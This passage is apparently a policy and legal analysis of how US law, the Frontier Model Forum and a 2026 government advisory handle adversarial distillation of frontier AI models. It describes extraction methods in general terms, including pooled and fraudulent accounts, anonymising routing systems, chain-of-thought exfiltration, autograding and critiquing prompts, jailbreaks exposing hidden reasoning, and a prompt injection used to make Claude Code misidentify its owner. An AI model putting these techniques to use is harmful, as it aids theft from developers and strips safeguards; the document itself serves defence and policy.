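- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
- a vulnerability, including unusual activity that suggests one exists
- a way of getting a legitimate user to help defeat a security control without realising it
- malicious remote access to a system or control over it
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of the information taken
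- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it

A defensive measure is anything applied to a system, or to the information on it, that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. A rule that flags ten accounts opened with the same card within an hour could qualify. The definition excludes measures that substantially harm someone else's system, so a developer might lose the Act's protection if it tried to ruin a copied model by giving the copier corrupted answers.

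Weight theft by intrusion fits these definitions easily. The use of false accounts is harder to fit, because a "cybersecurity threat" must be an action that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information. The definition also excludes any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service" or of a consumer licence.

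That exclusion probably does not cover a typical distillation campaign, because the words "solely" and "consumer" both narrow it. Someone who opens accounts with invented identities or stolen cards has done more than breach the terms, and businesses that use an API usually accept commercial terms rather than consumer ones. The exclusion would cover someone who pays for a personal subscription in their own name and trains a model on the answers.

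The main definition is the bigger problem, because during a distillation campaign the model keeps working and the attacker receives answers that any paying customer could have had. A developer could argue that its identity checks and country blocks are security controls, and that anyone who defeats them harms the security of the system. It could add that an attacker who gets the model to reveal reasoning the developer normally hides is exposing confidential information. A sceptical judge might reply that the checks mainly enforce a business policy, since a programmer in Shanghai who gets past them to fix some code does no obvious harm to the system.

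| Conduct | Is it a cybersecurity threat under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Breaking into a server to copy the weights | Yes |
| Using API keys stolen from another customer | Very likely |
| Using false identities and disguised networks to get round a ban | Probably, but open to argument |
| Reselling access to people the developer excludes | Open to argument, and stronger if the accounts are fraudulent |
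| Training on answers from a business account in the customer's real name | Probably not |
| Training on answers from a personal subscription in the customer's real name | No |

The Act could also protect a report about how attackers pass the identity checks, because it covers information about a "security vulnerability", which includes any weakness in a process that could help someone defeat a security control. The exclusion for consumer terms does not apply to vulnerabilities, but a developer would still have to show that its identity check was a security control. The antitrust exemption applies only when companies are helping to deal with a cybersecurity threat, so a report could be protected from a customer's lawsuit and still fall outside the exemption.

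FDD wants Congress to amend the Act to explicitly cover AI companies that cooperate with one another and with the government. This would be the simplest solution. An amendment could name large-scale extraction through false or stolen accounts and exclude customers who use their real names, so that not every breach of contract is treated as a cyberattack.

### What a protected company gets

The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* bars lawsuits against a company for monitoring its systems, or for sharing or receiving an indicator, as long as the company follows the Act. The company has no duty to share, and receiving a warning does not create a duty to act on it. A developer that gets a weak report from a rival can therefore investigate before closing anyone's account.

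To keep the protection from lawsuits when sharing with the government, a company generally also has to send electronic reports through the Department of Homeland Security's channel, which CISA runs. The main exceptions are follow-up messages about an indicator the company has already shared and messages from a regulated company to its own regulator about a threat. A developer can lawfully report a suspected crime to the FBI by email, but the protection may not apply.

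This gives CISA an advantage over the other possible hosts. The confidential channel in the Model Theft Bill would go to Commerce, so Congress would have to connect it to the Act or give it separate protection. The president can designate another agency to run a second channel under section 1504 of the U.S. Code, but cannot choose the Defense Department or the NSA.

The same section exempts indicators shared under the Act from freedom of information requests. A company that shares information keeps any legal privilege or trade secret protection, and it can mark what it sends as proprietary. The government may use the information to deal with cybersecurity threats or certain serious dangers, and to prosecute crimes such as fraud, espionage and trade secret theft. It may not use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities, except to inform new cybersecurity rules.

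Breaches of export controls are not on the list of crimes, which should give some reassurance to a cloud provider that fears reporting its own mistake. But the protection against regulators covers only "lawful" activities, and the government may also use a report to respond to a specific threat of serious economic harm. Officials might say that a large distillation campaign is such a threat.

CISA has to pass the indicators it receives to the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury, and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. BIS is part of Commerce, so a developer that wants to decide whether BIS sees its full file should send CISA only the indicators at first and hold back the rest.

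The Act does not allow a federal agency to make its warnings conditional on a company sharing indicators in return. A government host would therefore have trouble limiting detailed reports to members that contribute, though a private group of developers could still do so.

### Customers' data

Before sharing an indicator, a company has to remove any personal information that it knows identifies someone and that is not directly related to the threat. It can do this by reviewing each report or by using software. It also has to secure the indicators it sends and receives.

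The words "directly related" allow some personal data to stay in. An email address that attackers used to open 50 accounts is part of the evidence, even if it contains a person's name, but the address of a customer whose card they stole usually isn't. Software may find both addresses but can't easily tell which one belongs to the attacker, so someone who understands the case should check anything that identifies a person.

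The Act overrides other American laws that would prevent the sharing it authorises, including state privacy laws, but it does not override contracts or terms of service. Amazon must therefore still keep its promise not to give its customers' prompts to the model's developer, so it would have to change its contracts or share only what they allow. It could perhaps tell Anthropic that a payment hash matched 60 accounts without sharing any prompts.

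American law also can't remove a customer's rights under European privacy law. The Act authorises sharing only with the US government and non-federal entities, a term that excludes foreign powers, so a developer that wants to warn a British agency directly would need a different legal basis.

### Is the Act in force?

In early December 2026 the Act was still in force, but it was due to expire on 11 December. Congress had already let it lapse twice.

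| Dates | Status |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 11 November 2025 | Lapsed during the government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force |
| 31 January to 2 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding law |

Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains that the first extension restored the protections without changing them. The renewal of 3 February 2026 was retroactive to 30 September 2025, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), so it also covered what companies had shared during the lapses. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported that Congress passed another short extension in September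 2026. On 23 November, Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave the expiry date as 11 December.

The House version of the defence bill would extend the Act through 2035 and, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, add a definition of AI to the law. That definition would not settle whether distillation is a threat. The Senate failed to begin debate on its own version in July, by a vote of 50 to 46. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still described the bill's future as uncertain.

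Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants to address free speech concerns at the same time. He will lose the chair when Democrats take control in January, which may make a long extension easier in 2027, but that would be too late for a company that wants to share information on 12 December.

If the Act lapses, it will still protect information companies shared while it was in force. New reports would not be protected unless Congress again made the renewal retroactive, and a careful lawyer won't count on that. Developers that have a report ready should therefore send it before the deadline. They could also agree now on a smaller set of fields they would be willing to share without the Act's protection.

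The practical effect of a lapse is unclear. Industry groups told House leaders that Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, depends on the Act's protections. But Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reported that the 2025 lapse seemed to have had a limited effect on sharing. Companies with established contacts may have kept sharing. AI developers are only starting to share, so their lawyers would have less experience to reassure them.

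### Closed meetings

A developer may also refuse to discuss an attack in a meeting that outsiders can attend. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, when an agency sets up a group with outside members to give it collective advice, it normally has to announce the meetings, open them to the public and release the group's papers. The agency can close a meeting to protect trade secrets or classified information, but it has to justify this beforehand, which is too slow for an attack campaign that may last only a few days.

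The Commerce Department could interview OpenAI, Anthropic and Google separately without triggering the law, because each would be giving its own view. It could also bring companies together just to exchange facts. The law could apply if officials asked the group to agree on a recommendation, such as which signs of distillation should justify closing an account.

The Department of Homeland Security created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in 2006 under section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, which lets the secretary exempt an advisory committee from the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The exemption let companies and officials discuss weaknesses and agree on advice in private. The department ended CIPAC in March 2025, leaving companies without that forum for more than a year.

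Its successor is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. Edwards reported in July 2026 that it would operate for an initial two years, which the secretary could extend under section 871. Its councils cover established infrastructure sectors, problems that affect several sectors, particular regions, and industries that span sectors or do not fit the traditional ones. An industry council would suit AI developers and cloud providers best, since AI is not yet its own sector.

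Before speaking freely, a company should check the council's charter to see which meetings and papers are exempt from the 1972 law. Antitrust law still applies in closed meetings, so the council would need an agenda, a lawyer in the room and a ban on discussing prices or future products. Section 871 applies only to Homeland Security, so Commerce could not use it to hold private group meetings for its own consultation.

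### Sorting the fields of a report

Suppose Anthropic finds 40 accounts that share a payment card and wants to warn OpenAI and Google. Its draft report has five fields.

| Field | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payment hash | Safe | It links accounts without revealing the card number or what anyone paid |
| Network address | Safe | It is technical data of the kind the 2014 statement describes |
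| Prompt text | Safe after editing | The repeated wording shows the attacker's method, but the rest may contain personal data or business secrets |
| Customer name | Unsafe | Customer lists fall outside the antitrust exemption, and the name may belong to a victim of identity theft |
| Price plan | Unsafe | It could help rivals align their prices, and they don't need it to find the accounts |

A hash is a value that software computes from the card number. Two companies that hash the same card get the same result, so they can find a match without exchanging the number. An ordinary hash does not protect the number well enough, because a computer can quickly try every possibility. The first six digits of a 16-digit card number identify the issuer and the last is a check digit, which leaves at most a billion possibilities for each issuer. The developers should add a secret key to the calculation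 and keep the key out of the reports.

Anthropic should include the dates when the accounts used the network address, and say whether it belongs to a routing service or a virtual private network. Otherwise OpenAI might investigate hundreds of ordinary customers who used the same address.

Anthropic could edit the prompts by replacing each part that changes from one prompt to the next with a label. Google could still search for the same pattern using "Grade this answer by [name] about [medical condition]". If the wording is distinctive enough to reveal one of Anthropic's legitimate customers, sharing a short description is safer.

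The customer's name may be useful if the attackers invented it. Anthropic could share a false company name that appears on 12 of the accounts after checking that no real company uses it. It could also give a real name to the FBI in a report of suspected fraud, without sending it to competitors. Instead of the price plan, it could share whether the accounts used the API or a subscription, which helps the other companies search and reveals little about prices.

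These decisions assume that the campaign counts as a cybersecurity threat and that the Act is in force. Without the Act, the antitrust risk of the edited report would still be low, because technical data and a defensive purpose also count in its favour under rule-of-reason review. The privacy risk would rise more, and Anthropic would have to check whether its privacy policy, its contracts and the law where its customers live allow it to share the payment hash and the network address.

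## Exchange among the developers: the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the main private channel through which Anthropic could send OpenAI and Google a report about 40 linked accounts, once its lawyers have approved it. The Forum is a non-profit for companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Its members signed an agreement on sharing threats in March 2025, and by April 2026 some were using the Forum to counter distillation. Outsiders know a fair amount about what the agreement allows, but very little about what members have shared.

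### Who belongs

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, listed the same six members for a House subcommittee in June 2026 (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). In September, the Forum's *Publications* page, which also carries its news, showed no new members.

Member fees fund the Forum, and members' representatives sit on its board, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. To qualify, a company needs a model that outperforms everything that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. In 2024, the Forum's *Membership* page also required a company to publish its guidelines for assessing risks, show that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a release, and support the Forum financially for at least three years. A university or a payment company could not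 join on these terms, even if it had useful evidence.

### What the agreement covers

The Forum spent about a year with its members' lawyers and technical experts deciding what they could share. It also tried a simpler arrangement, described in its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

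All members signed the final agreement. Sharing is voluntary and limited to members, and the information must fit one of three categories. The model theft examples below are illustrative and do not come from the Forum.

| Category | The Forum's examples | A possible model theft example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, data poisoning | A prompt that makes a model reveal reasoning its developer hides |
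| Threats | Threat actors, attack routes, cyber threat indicators | A payment hash that links 40 false accounts |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, model autonomy | Test results showing that a copied model can plan a cyberattack |

Distillation through false accounts fits the second category fairly well, because the Forum defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. But the agreement is meant for serious risks to national security and public safety, and a developer that loses customers to a cheap copy mainly suffers a commercial loss. In its February 2026 brief on distillation, the Forum argues that copying is also a safety risk because a copier can reproduce a model's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole added that once a copier openly releases such a model, anyone can misuse it. This argument is much stronger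 for a campaign to copy a model's hacking skills than for one that collects translations.

The agreement also restricts what members do with the information they receive. The Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, all for safety and security, including threat detection, safety research and fixing a company's own weaknesses. If Anthropic describes a prompt that exposes Claude's hidden reasoning, OpenAI may test its own models against the prompt but may not use it to learn how Claude solves problems and build a better product. Anthropic would have trouble proving a breach, though, because OpenAI's engineers would still remember the prompt when working on its products.

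In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) called the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear. The May brief has since explained the permitted uses, but not how quickly a warning reaches the other members, who receives it, or what happens to a company that misuses it.

### Results from the first year

On 16 February 2026, the Forum reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which can serve harmless or dangerous purposes. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* says the exchange has helped members make their models safer, and the May brief also mentions concrete improvements.

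Neither document gives the number of reports or contributing members, or identifies any attack that sharing helped to stop. Counts alone would not prove much, as CISA's automated exchange showed, but that exchange's counts did let auditors discover how heavily it depended on one company. The Forum could depend as heavily on one member without anyone outside knowing. With only six members, it has some reason to be discreet about individual attacks, but a yearly total of reports and the number of contributors would reveal much less.

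The results are also little evidence about distillation, which is not among the examples in the February update. Jailbreaks are much easier to share than distillation reports. Google can test a jailbreak from OpenAI on Gemini within minutes, and the jailbreak contains no customer data. To use a distillation report, Google has to search its own customer records, decide whether the matches are innocent, and perhaps close paying accounts.

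### The distillation exchange of April 2026

On 6 April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. The fuller text in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

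FDD treated the news as an announcement by the three companies and wrote that they would also report publicly on Chinese attempts. In Bloomberg's more modest account, the companies wanted to detect campaigns, identify those responsible and keep them out, but antitrust uncertainty limited what they shared. Bloomberg did not name Amazon, Microsoft or Meta as participants.

The uncertainty remained in June, when Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies could share under antitrust and export control law. He said guidance on adversarial distillation would be especially valuable. He also wanted the government to explain when it might have to disclose information that companies had given it voluntarily. The answers would affect almost every report made through the exchange.

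The companies had a strong financial motive to continue anyway. One anonymous source told Bloomberg that US officials estimate unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in lost profit. That estimate is hard to assess without a published method.

The Forum's February brief at least gives members a common vocabulary. It calls collecting a model's step-by-step reasoning "chain-of-thought exfiltration". In "critiquing", the attacker submits reasoning from elsewhere and asks the model to improve it. In "autograding", the attacker has the model mark an answer and explain its marking criteria in full. If OpenAI reports a campaign of autograding prompts about computer code, Google knows roughly what to search for. Google still won't know whether the prompts it finds come from an attacker, because every method on the list has harmless uses, as the Forum acknowledges.

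### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum prepared the slides on information sharing from NIST's May workshop, and its brief explains the reasoning behind them. The Forum believes policymakers often confuse three activities and then design a system that does none of them well. A single distillation campaign could involve all three.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
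|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an event that meets set criteria | As soon as a company identifies an incident |
| Who to whom | Companies, researchers and governments to one another | Usually a company to an authority | Mostly within the affected company |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |
| Example | OpenAI warns Google about a reseller's payment details | OpenAI notifies an agency of a campaign above a legal threshold | OpenAI closes the accounts and saves its logs |

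The Forum would make the sharing of near misses and early warning signs voluntary. If the law required companies to report every suspicious cluster of accounts, officials would receive many false alarms, and companies might stop mentioning weak signals to one another.

It also warns that sharing should not accidentally create a reporting duty. Suppose a law gave developers 72 hours to report any large extraction campaign they knew about. If OpenAI sent Anthropic a payment hash and Anthropic found 60 matching accounts, the 72 hours might start before Anthropic could tell whether the accounts belonged to a distiller or to an employer paying for its staff. Anthropic's lawyers might then advise against running such searches in future.

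A legislator could avoid this by starting the deadline only when a company has confirmed an attack. But companies also have an interest in keeping their legal duties narrow. If the law exempted every incident that a member had discussed in the Forum, a member could avoid reporting a serious one by mentioning it there. A safer law would protect the message to other members and leave in place any duty to report the attack itself.

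The Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to the slides from the NIST workshop, but three of its members may soon belong to a body that sets reporting rules. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the companies hoped to launch their own standards body by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, wrote that it would reportedly set standards for reporting safety incidents, among other things, but that its enforcement powers were undecided. If that plan goes ahead, Forum members will want a written rule that a warning to a competitor doesn't count as an incident report.

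Live distillation campaigns don't fit neatly into the Forum's scheme. A warning about one is information sharing, but it has to arrive as quickly as an incident response. A warning held until the Forum's next scheduled meeting would come too late to interrupt a campaign like MiniMax's.

### Evidence outside the Forum

MeriTalk reported that the US agencies' September advisory named xAI's Grok as a target alongside Claude, GPT and Gemini. xAI does not belong to the Forum. If a campaign divided 400 accounts evenly among the four developers, the three members could find at most 300 by comparing their records, which is probably enough to spot a shared payment card. xAI would be at a greater disadvantage, because it could examine only its own 100 accounts and would get no warning through the Forum. If the members all closed the attacker's accounts, the attacker could also move more of its traffic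 to Grok.

xAI's models would probably meet the capability test for membership, but xAI's own distillation of OpenAI's models gives the existing members a reason to hesitate. If OpenAI explained its detection methods to xAI, it might be teaching another distiller how to avoid them. The same worry applies inside the Forum, to the extent that its members distil one another's models.

Cloud providers are a less obvious gap, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the largest American cloud platforms and are all members. But a company's AI safety team may attend the Forum without having access to its cloud customers' records. The Forum's agreement also does not override Amazon's promise to keep its cloud customers' prompts from the model's developer. Members could still ask the cloud teams to check a payment hash if their contracts allow it.

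Routing services, smaller hosts, resellers and academics also have evidence or expertise that the Forum lacks. Third parties also sell conversation logs, a practice Tom's Hardware considers harder to stop than direct attacks. The best evidence of such a sale may come from an app company that has no contact with the Forum.

### A small group or a wide one

The Forum defends its small membership and narrow scope as a way to bring together teams that work on the same problems. It argues that with a vague mandate, members would receive too much irrelevant material, while important warnings would fail to reach anyone responsible for acting on them. Meserole also advised Congress to favour meaningful information over large volumes of data, and to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones. The Forum has an interest in the second recommendation because it is one of those channels, but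 the advice is consistent with what users of commercial threat feeds wanted.

Secrecy is another good reason to keep the membership small. A reseller that learns which payment card exposed it can switch to another the same day, and every new member could leak that information. Six companies form 15 pairs that have to trust each other, while a hundred form 4,950.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in July 2026 and the Linux Foundation now runs, shows what a wider group might look like. It has more than 100 members, including Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. It aims to develop and share tools for AI safety and cybersecurity. In Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), Nvidia's Mark Weatherford answered doubts that rivals would share by pointing to how many companies had joined. Hundreds more were waiting for the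 Linux Foundation to vet them. He also conceded that some would always ask whether sharing was in their own interest.

The alliance could be a good way to distribute detection software that any company can run on its own records. It would be poorly suited to sharing a list of suspicious customers, especially because the developers with most of the evidence are not members.

The case for widening the Forum is still strong, because attackers also target developers outside it. A closed group of large companies could also leave smaller developers with weaker defences, giving the largest companies a commercial advantage from an exchange meant to serve public safety. IAPS considers industry's defences necessary but insufficient, which is a reason to also connect the group to government.

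Members could exchange full reports with each other, send xAI and the routing services only the indicators they need to search their records, and publish general descriptions of the attackers' methods. A routing service could reply, for example, that it had found 30 matches, without identifying anyone. A member could then ask for more information through its lawyers or the FBI.

In its February update, the Forum proposed a pilot of voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and further channels to governments where needed. In May it was still working on the expansion, and its news page in September did not mention a pilot. xAI would be a sensible first participant, since the September advisory suggests that it faces some of the same attackers as the members. The members could begin by sharing payment hashes and network addresses while keeping their detection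 methods to themselves.

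## What the US government has told the companies

Even when developers compare records, they cannot see who is behind a reseller or what a Chinese competitor's engineers are planning. In April 2026 the White House promised to share what the government knew. The main public result was an advisory on 8 September, in which the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six Chinese companies and listed the American models they had allegedly copied. It describes the attackers' methods well, but some of its dates can't be right as written, and outsiders can check little of the evidence.

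### The April memorandum

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4) on 23 April. He addressed it to the heads of federal agencies but also shared it on social media, according to Reuters' *White House accuses China of industrial-scale theft of AI technology, FT reports* (2026). He probably had readers in Beijing in mind too, since the American and Chinese leaders were due to meet the following month.

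Kratsios wrote that the government had information about deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models, mainly by entities in China. The campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, and used jailbreaks that exposed proprietary information. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), he argued that copiers can release cheaper products that do about as well on selected benchmarks, and can remove the original's safety protections. He did not claim that the copies matched the originals.

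The memorandum commits the government to four things:

- sharing information with American AI companies about the attackers and their tactics
- enabling companies to coordinate better against the campaigns
- developing best practices with industry for identifying, mitigating and remediating distillation
- exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable

Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called this the first major US response to the developers' complaints. Agencies could start work on the information and best practices under their existing powers. Coordination between companies was harder because it depended partly on antitrust guidance, which the Frontier Model Forum was still requesting in June.

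In Digital Policy Alert's summary, none of the commitments has a deadline, a budget or a lead agency. IAPS wanted the White House to add specific accountability mechanisms and to address the copiers' access to advanced chips.

The memorandum also names no companies, as Defense One (2026) pointed out. The next day, however, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other countries about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

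According to the text Just Security quotes, the promise to share information covers "unauthorized, industrial-scale distillation" by foreign actors. It therefore does not cover permitted distillation or anything American developers do to one another.

### The six companies

Kratsios accused Moonshot by name in June, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Three months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI published allegations against Moonshot and five other companies. The last entry in the table is based on Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

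| Company | Period | American sources | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | Training R1 and V3, including for legal work and writing |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 names, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Training Kimi K2 and K3, including for coding and maths |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Coding, customer service and image creation |
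| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models, and the Claude Code programming tool | Improving M2's reasoning and coding |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Nine Claude and GPT models | Improving Step 4's coding and its ability to carry out tasks |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies date the campaigns as a group to "at least late 2024", but only DeepSeek's entry goes back that far. Their total of billions of tokens across millions of exchanges is less precise than what Anthropic had already published about its own service. The accusation against Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, none of which Anthropic had named in February, was more useful news for developers.

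### How the requests travel

The Chinese companies reach American models through the developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, routing services that automatically hide details about the user, and transfer stations. They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of programmers.

The agencies describe central systems that manage all this traffic. Each one removes identifying details from an engineer's request and picks a route based on price and how much each account can still use. If a provider blocks that route, the system automatically switches to another. The companies also test the quality of the answers to find out whether a provider has started sending them worse ones.

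To find campaigns spread out in this way, the agencies want model developers, cloud platforms and routing services to compare suspicious activity. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) objects that the agencies did not say who would bring these companies together or what legal protection the companies would need.

Some of the details are about individual companies. StepFun pooled its employees' accounts and spread the work among them. MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product by using prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into the text a model reads.

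The agencies matched these methods to ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the American non-profit MITRE. ATLAS sorts attacks by tactic (the attacker's aim) and technique (how the attacker achieves it). Help Net Security lists ten tactics in the advisory, including "resource development", "exfiltration" and "impact". Opening false accounts would count as resource development. If OpenAI and Amazon both use these labels, they can compare cases more easily.

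The catalogue does not fit distillation perfectly. MITRE defines "defense evasion" as avoiding AI-enabled security software, while a distiller may mainly need to get past identity and billing checks. According to SecureWorld, the agencies also found four methods that ATLAS does not include:

- getting round regional and subscription limits with pooled accounts
- routing requests through one central system
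- automatically removing identifying details
- choosing routes to reduce costs

Security Affairs' *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* quotes a passage in which the agencies treat the methods missing from ATLAS as evidence of significant investment and operational maturity. That fairly describes the whole system, but central routing and cost control are weak evidence on their own, because legitimate routing services do both for ordinary customers.

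### The signs of a campaign

Help Net Security, Security Affairs and SecureWorld report these signs from the advisory:

- one account in use from several network addresses and types of software
- continuous use, with none of the breaks a person would take
- new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately
- an unusual ratio between subscription use and API use
- accounts that act together or have similar registration and payment details
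- sudden changes in identifying details
- frequent switching between models
- thousands to millions of queries on one topic

Honest customers would match some of these signs, such as a programmer who leaves an AI agent working overnight, just as they would match some of the circumstances listed in the Model Theft Bill. Security Affairs says the agencies are relying on the combination of signs, but the reported signs include no thresholds, so each developer has to work out from its own traffic which combinations are rare among legitimate customers.

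CISA's *Cybersecurity Alerts & Advisories* defines an advisory as a detailed report that includes the attackers' tactics and indicators of compromise, which are the specific traces an intrusion leaves. Another 2026 advisory, about attacks on industrial control equipment, came with files of indicators that security software could load directly (CISA, 2026). The distillation signs describe behaviour instead, so a developer must first turn them into searches of its own records.

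The agencies have good reason not to publish more specific indicators, because the six accused companies and their resellers can read the advisory too. Even the general signs may become somewhat less useful, because it is easy to program a pause at night. The agencies would have to send developers anything more specific privately.

### Do the dates add up?

The developers' public release dates provide a simple test of the allegations, because a Chinese developer cannot train a model on the outputs of an American model that does not yet exist.

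| Chinese model | Released | Alleged source | Source released | Could the source have helped the first version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | December 2024 and January 2025 | GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | December 2024 and January 2025 | Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | December 2024 and January 2025 | GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | December 2024 and January 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |
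| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| MiniMax M2 | October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | No |

At least eight of the 12 models on DeepSeek's list came out after R1. DeepSeek kept updating V3 and R1 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions. That would explain most of the mismatch in dates, but not the inclusion of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September, well after the alleged campaign's "mid-2025" end.

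MiniMax also released later versions of M2, including M2.7 (CNAS, 2026). Outputs from Gemini 3 Pro could have helped train those versions but not the original.

The agencies say DeepSeek targeted reasoning, but their list of models leaves out o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that was already available while DeepSeek was developing R1. The list is therefore poor evidence that DeepSeek copied the main advance in R1, the model that made the company famous. Distillation may still have contributed, because GPT-4o could have written out its steps when asked.

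Moonshot could have used Claude Fable 5's outputs late in Kimi K3's training, but it would hardly have had time to build the whole model on them. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, dates from June 2026, and researchers were already arguing about Kimi K3 in July.

Moonshot's list has other oddities. It counts Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Nano Banana separately, although they are two names for the same model. It includes GPT-3, which dates from 2020 and would be a strange choice of model to copy from in 2025. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and adapt, so using it is hardly evidence of extracting restricted capabilities.

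The agencies may have obtained lists of model names from the companies' own systems and added the dates and purposes later. A routing tool's settings, for example, could easily contain nicknames and outdated models. This is a guess, but it would explain both the detail and the mistakes. The campaigns may still have happened, but the mistakes are a good reason to ask for better evidence before punishing a company for copying a particular model.

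### What the agencies have shown

The agencies blame the companies, rather than the Chinese state, for the campaigns. They write that the activity took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". US intelligence analysts normally use "likely" to mean a probability of 55 to 80%. SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop describes the practice as tacitly encouraged by Beijing, which goes further than the agencies' wording because officials can know about a campaign without encouraging it.

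The agencies base their claim that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The agencies do not measure how much distillation improved any of the models, a question the developers' earlier disclosures also left open.

The agencies cite DeepSeek's own technical report to challenge its well-known training cost of $5.6 million, arguing that the figure leaves out the true cost of data from distillation. SecureWorld points out that the agencies offer no independent estimate. DeepSeek had said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, so the agencies are partly correcting how other people have used it.

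Some of the evidence appears to have come from the companies that the advisory is supposed to inform. According to SecureWorld, the advisory refers to industry disclosures about networks of tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and to MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Anthropic had published similar details in February. Readers cannot tell whether the NSA confirmed them from another source or repeated them. If the NSA repeated them and Anthropic then cited the advisory as confirmation, Anthropic's own observation would be counted twice.

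The agencies may have much stronger evidence in classified form. But the public cannot see account logs, intercepted messages or anything that links a particular output to the training of a particular model.

### Replies from China and doubts elsewhere

The Chinese embassy in Washington had already called the April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. An essay from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the memorandum reflects American unease about China's progress, especially with open-source models, and is part of a new round of technology controls.

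Both explanations can be partly right, since a government can have a political reason to publicise a true claim. China's Commerce Ministry dismissed the September advisory as groundless, and the reports in CyberScoop and MeriTalk do not include replies from the accused companies. A useful reply would address specific claims, and DeepSeek could start with the source models released after R1.

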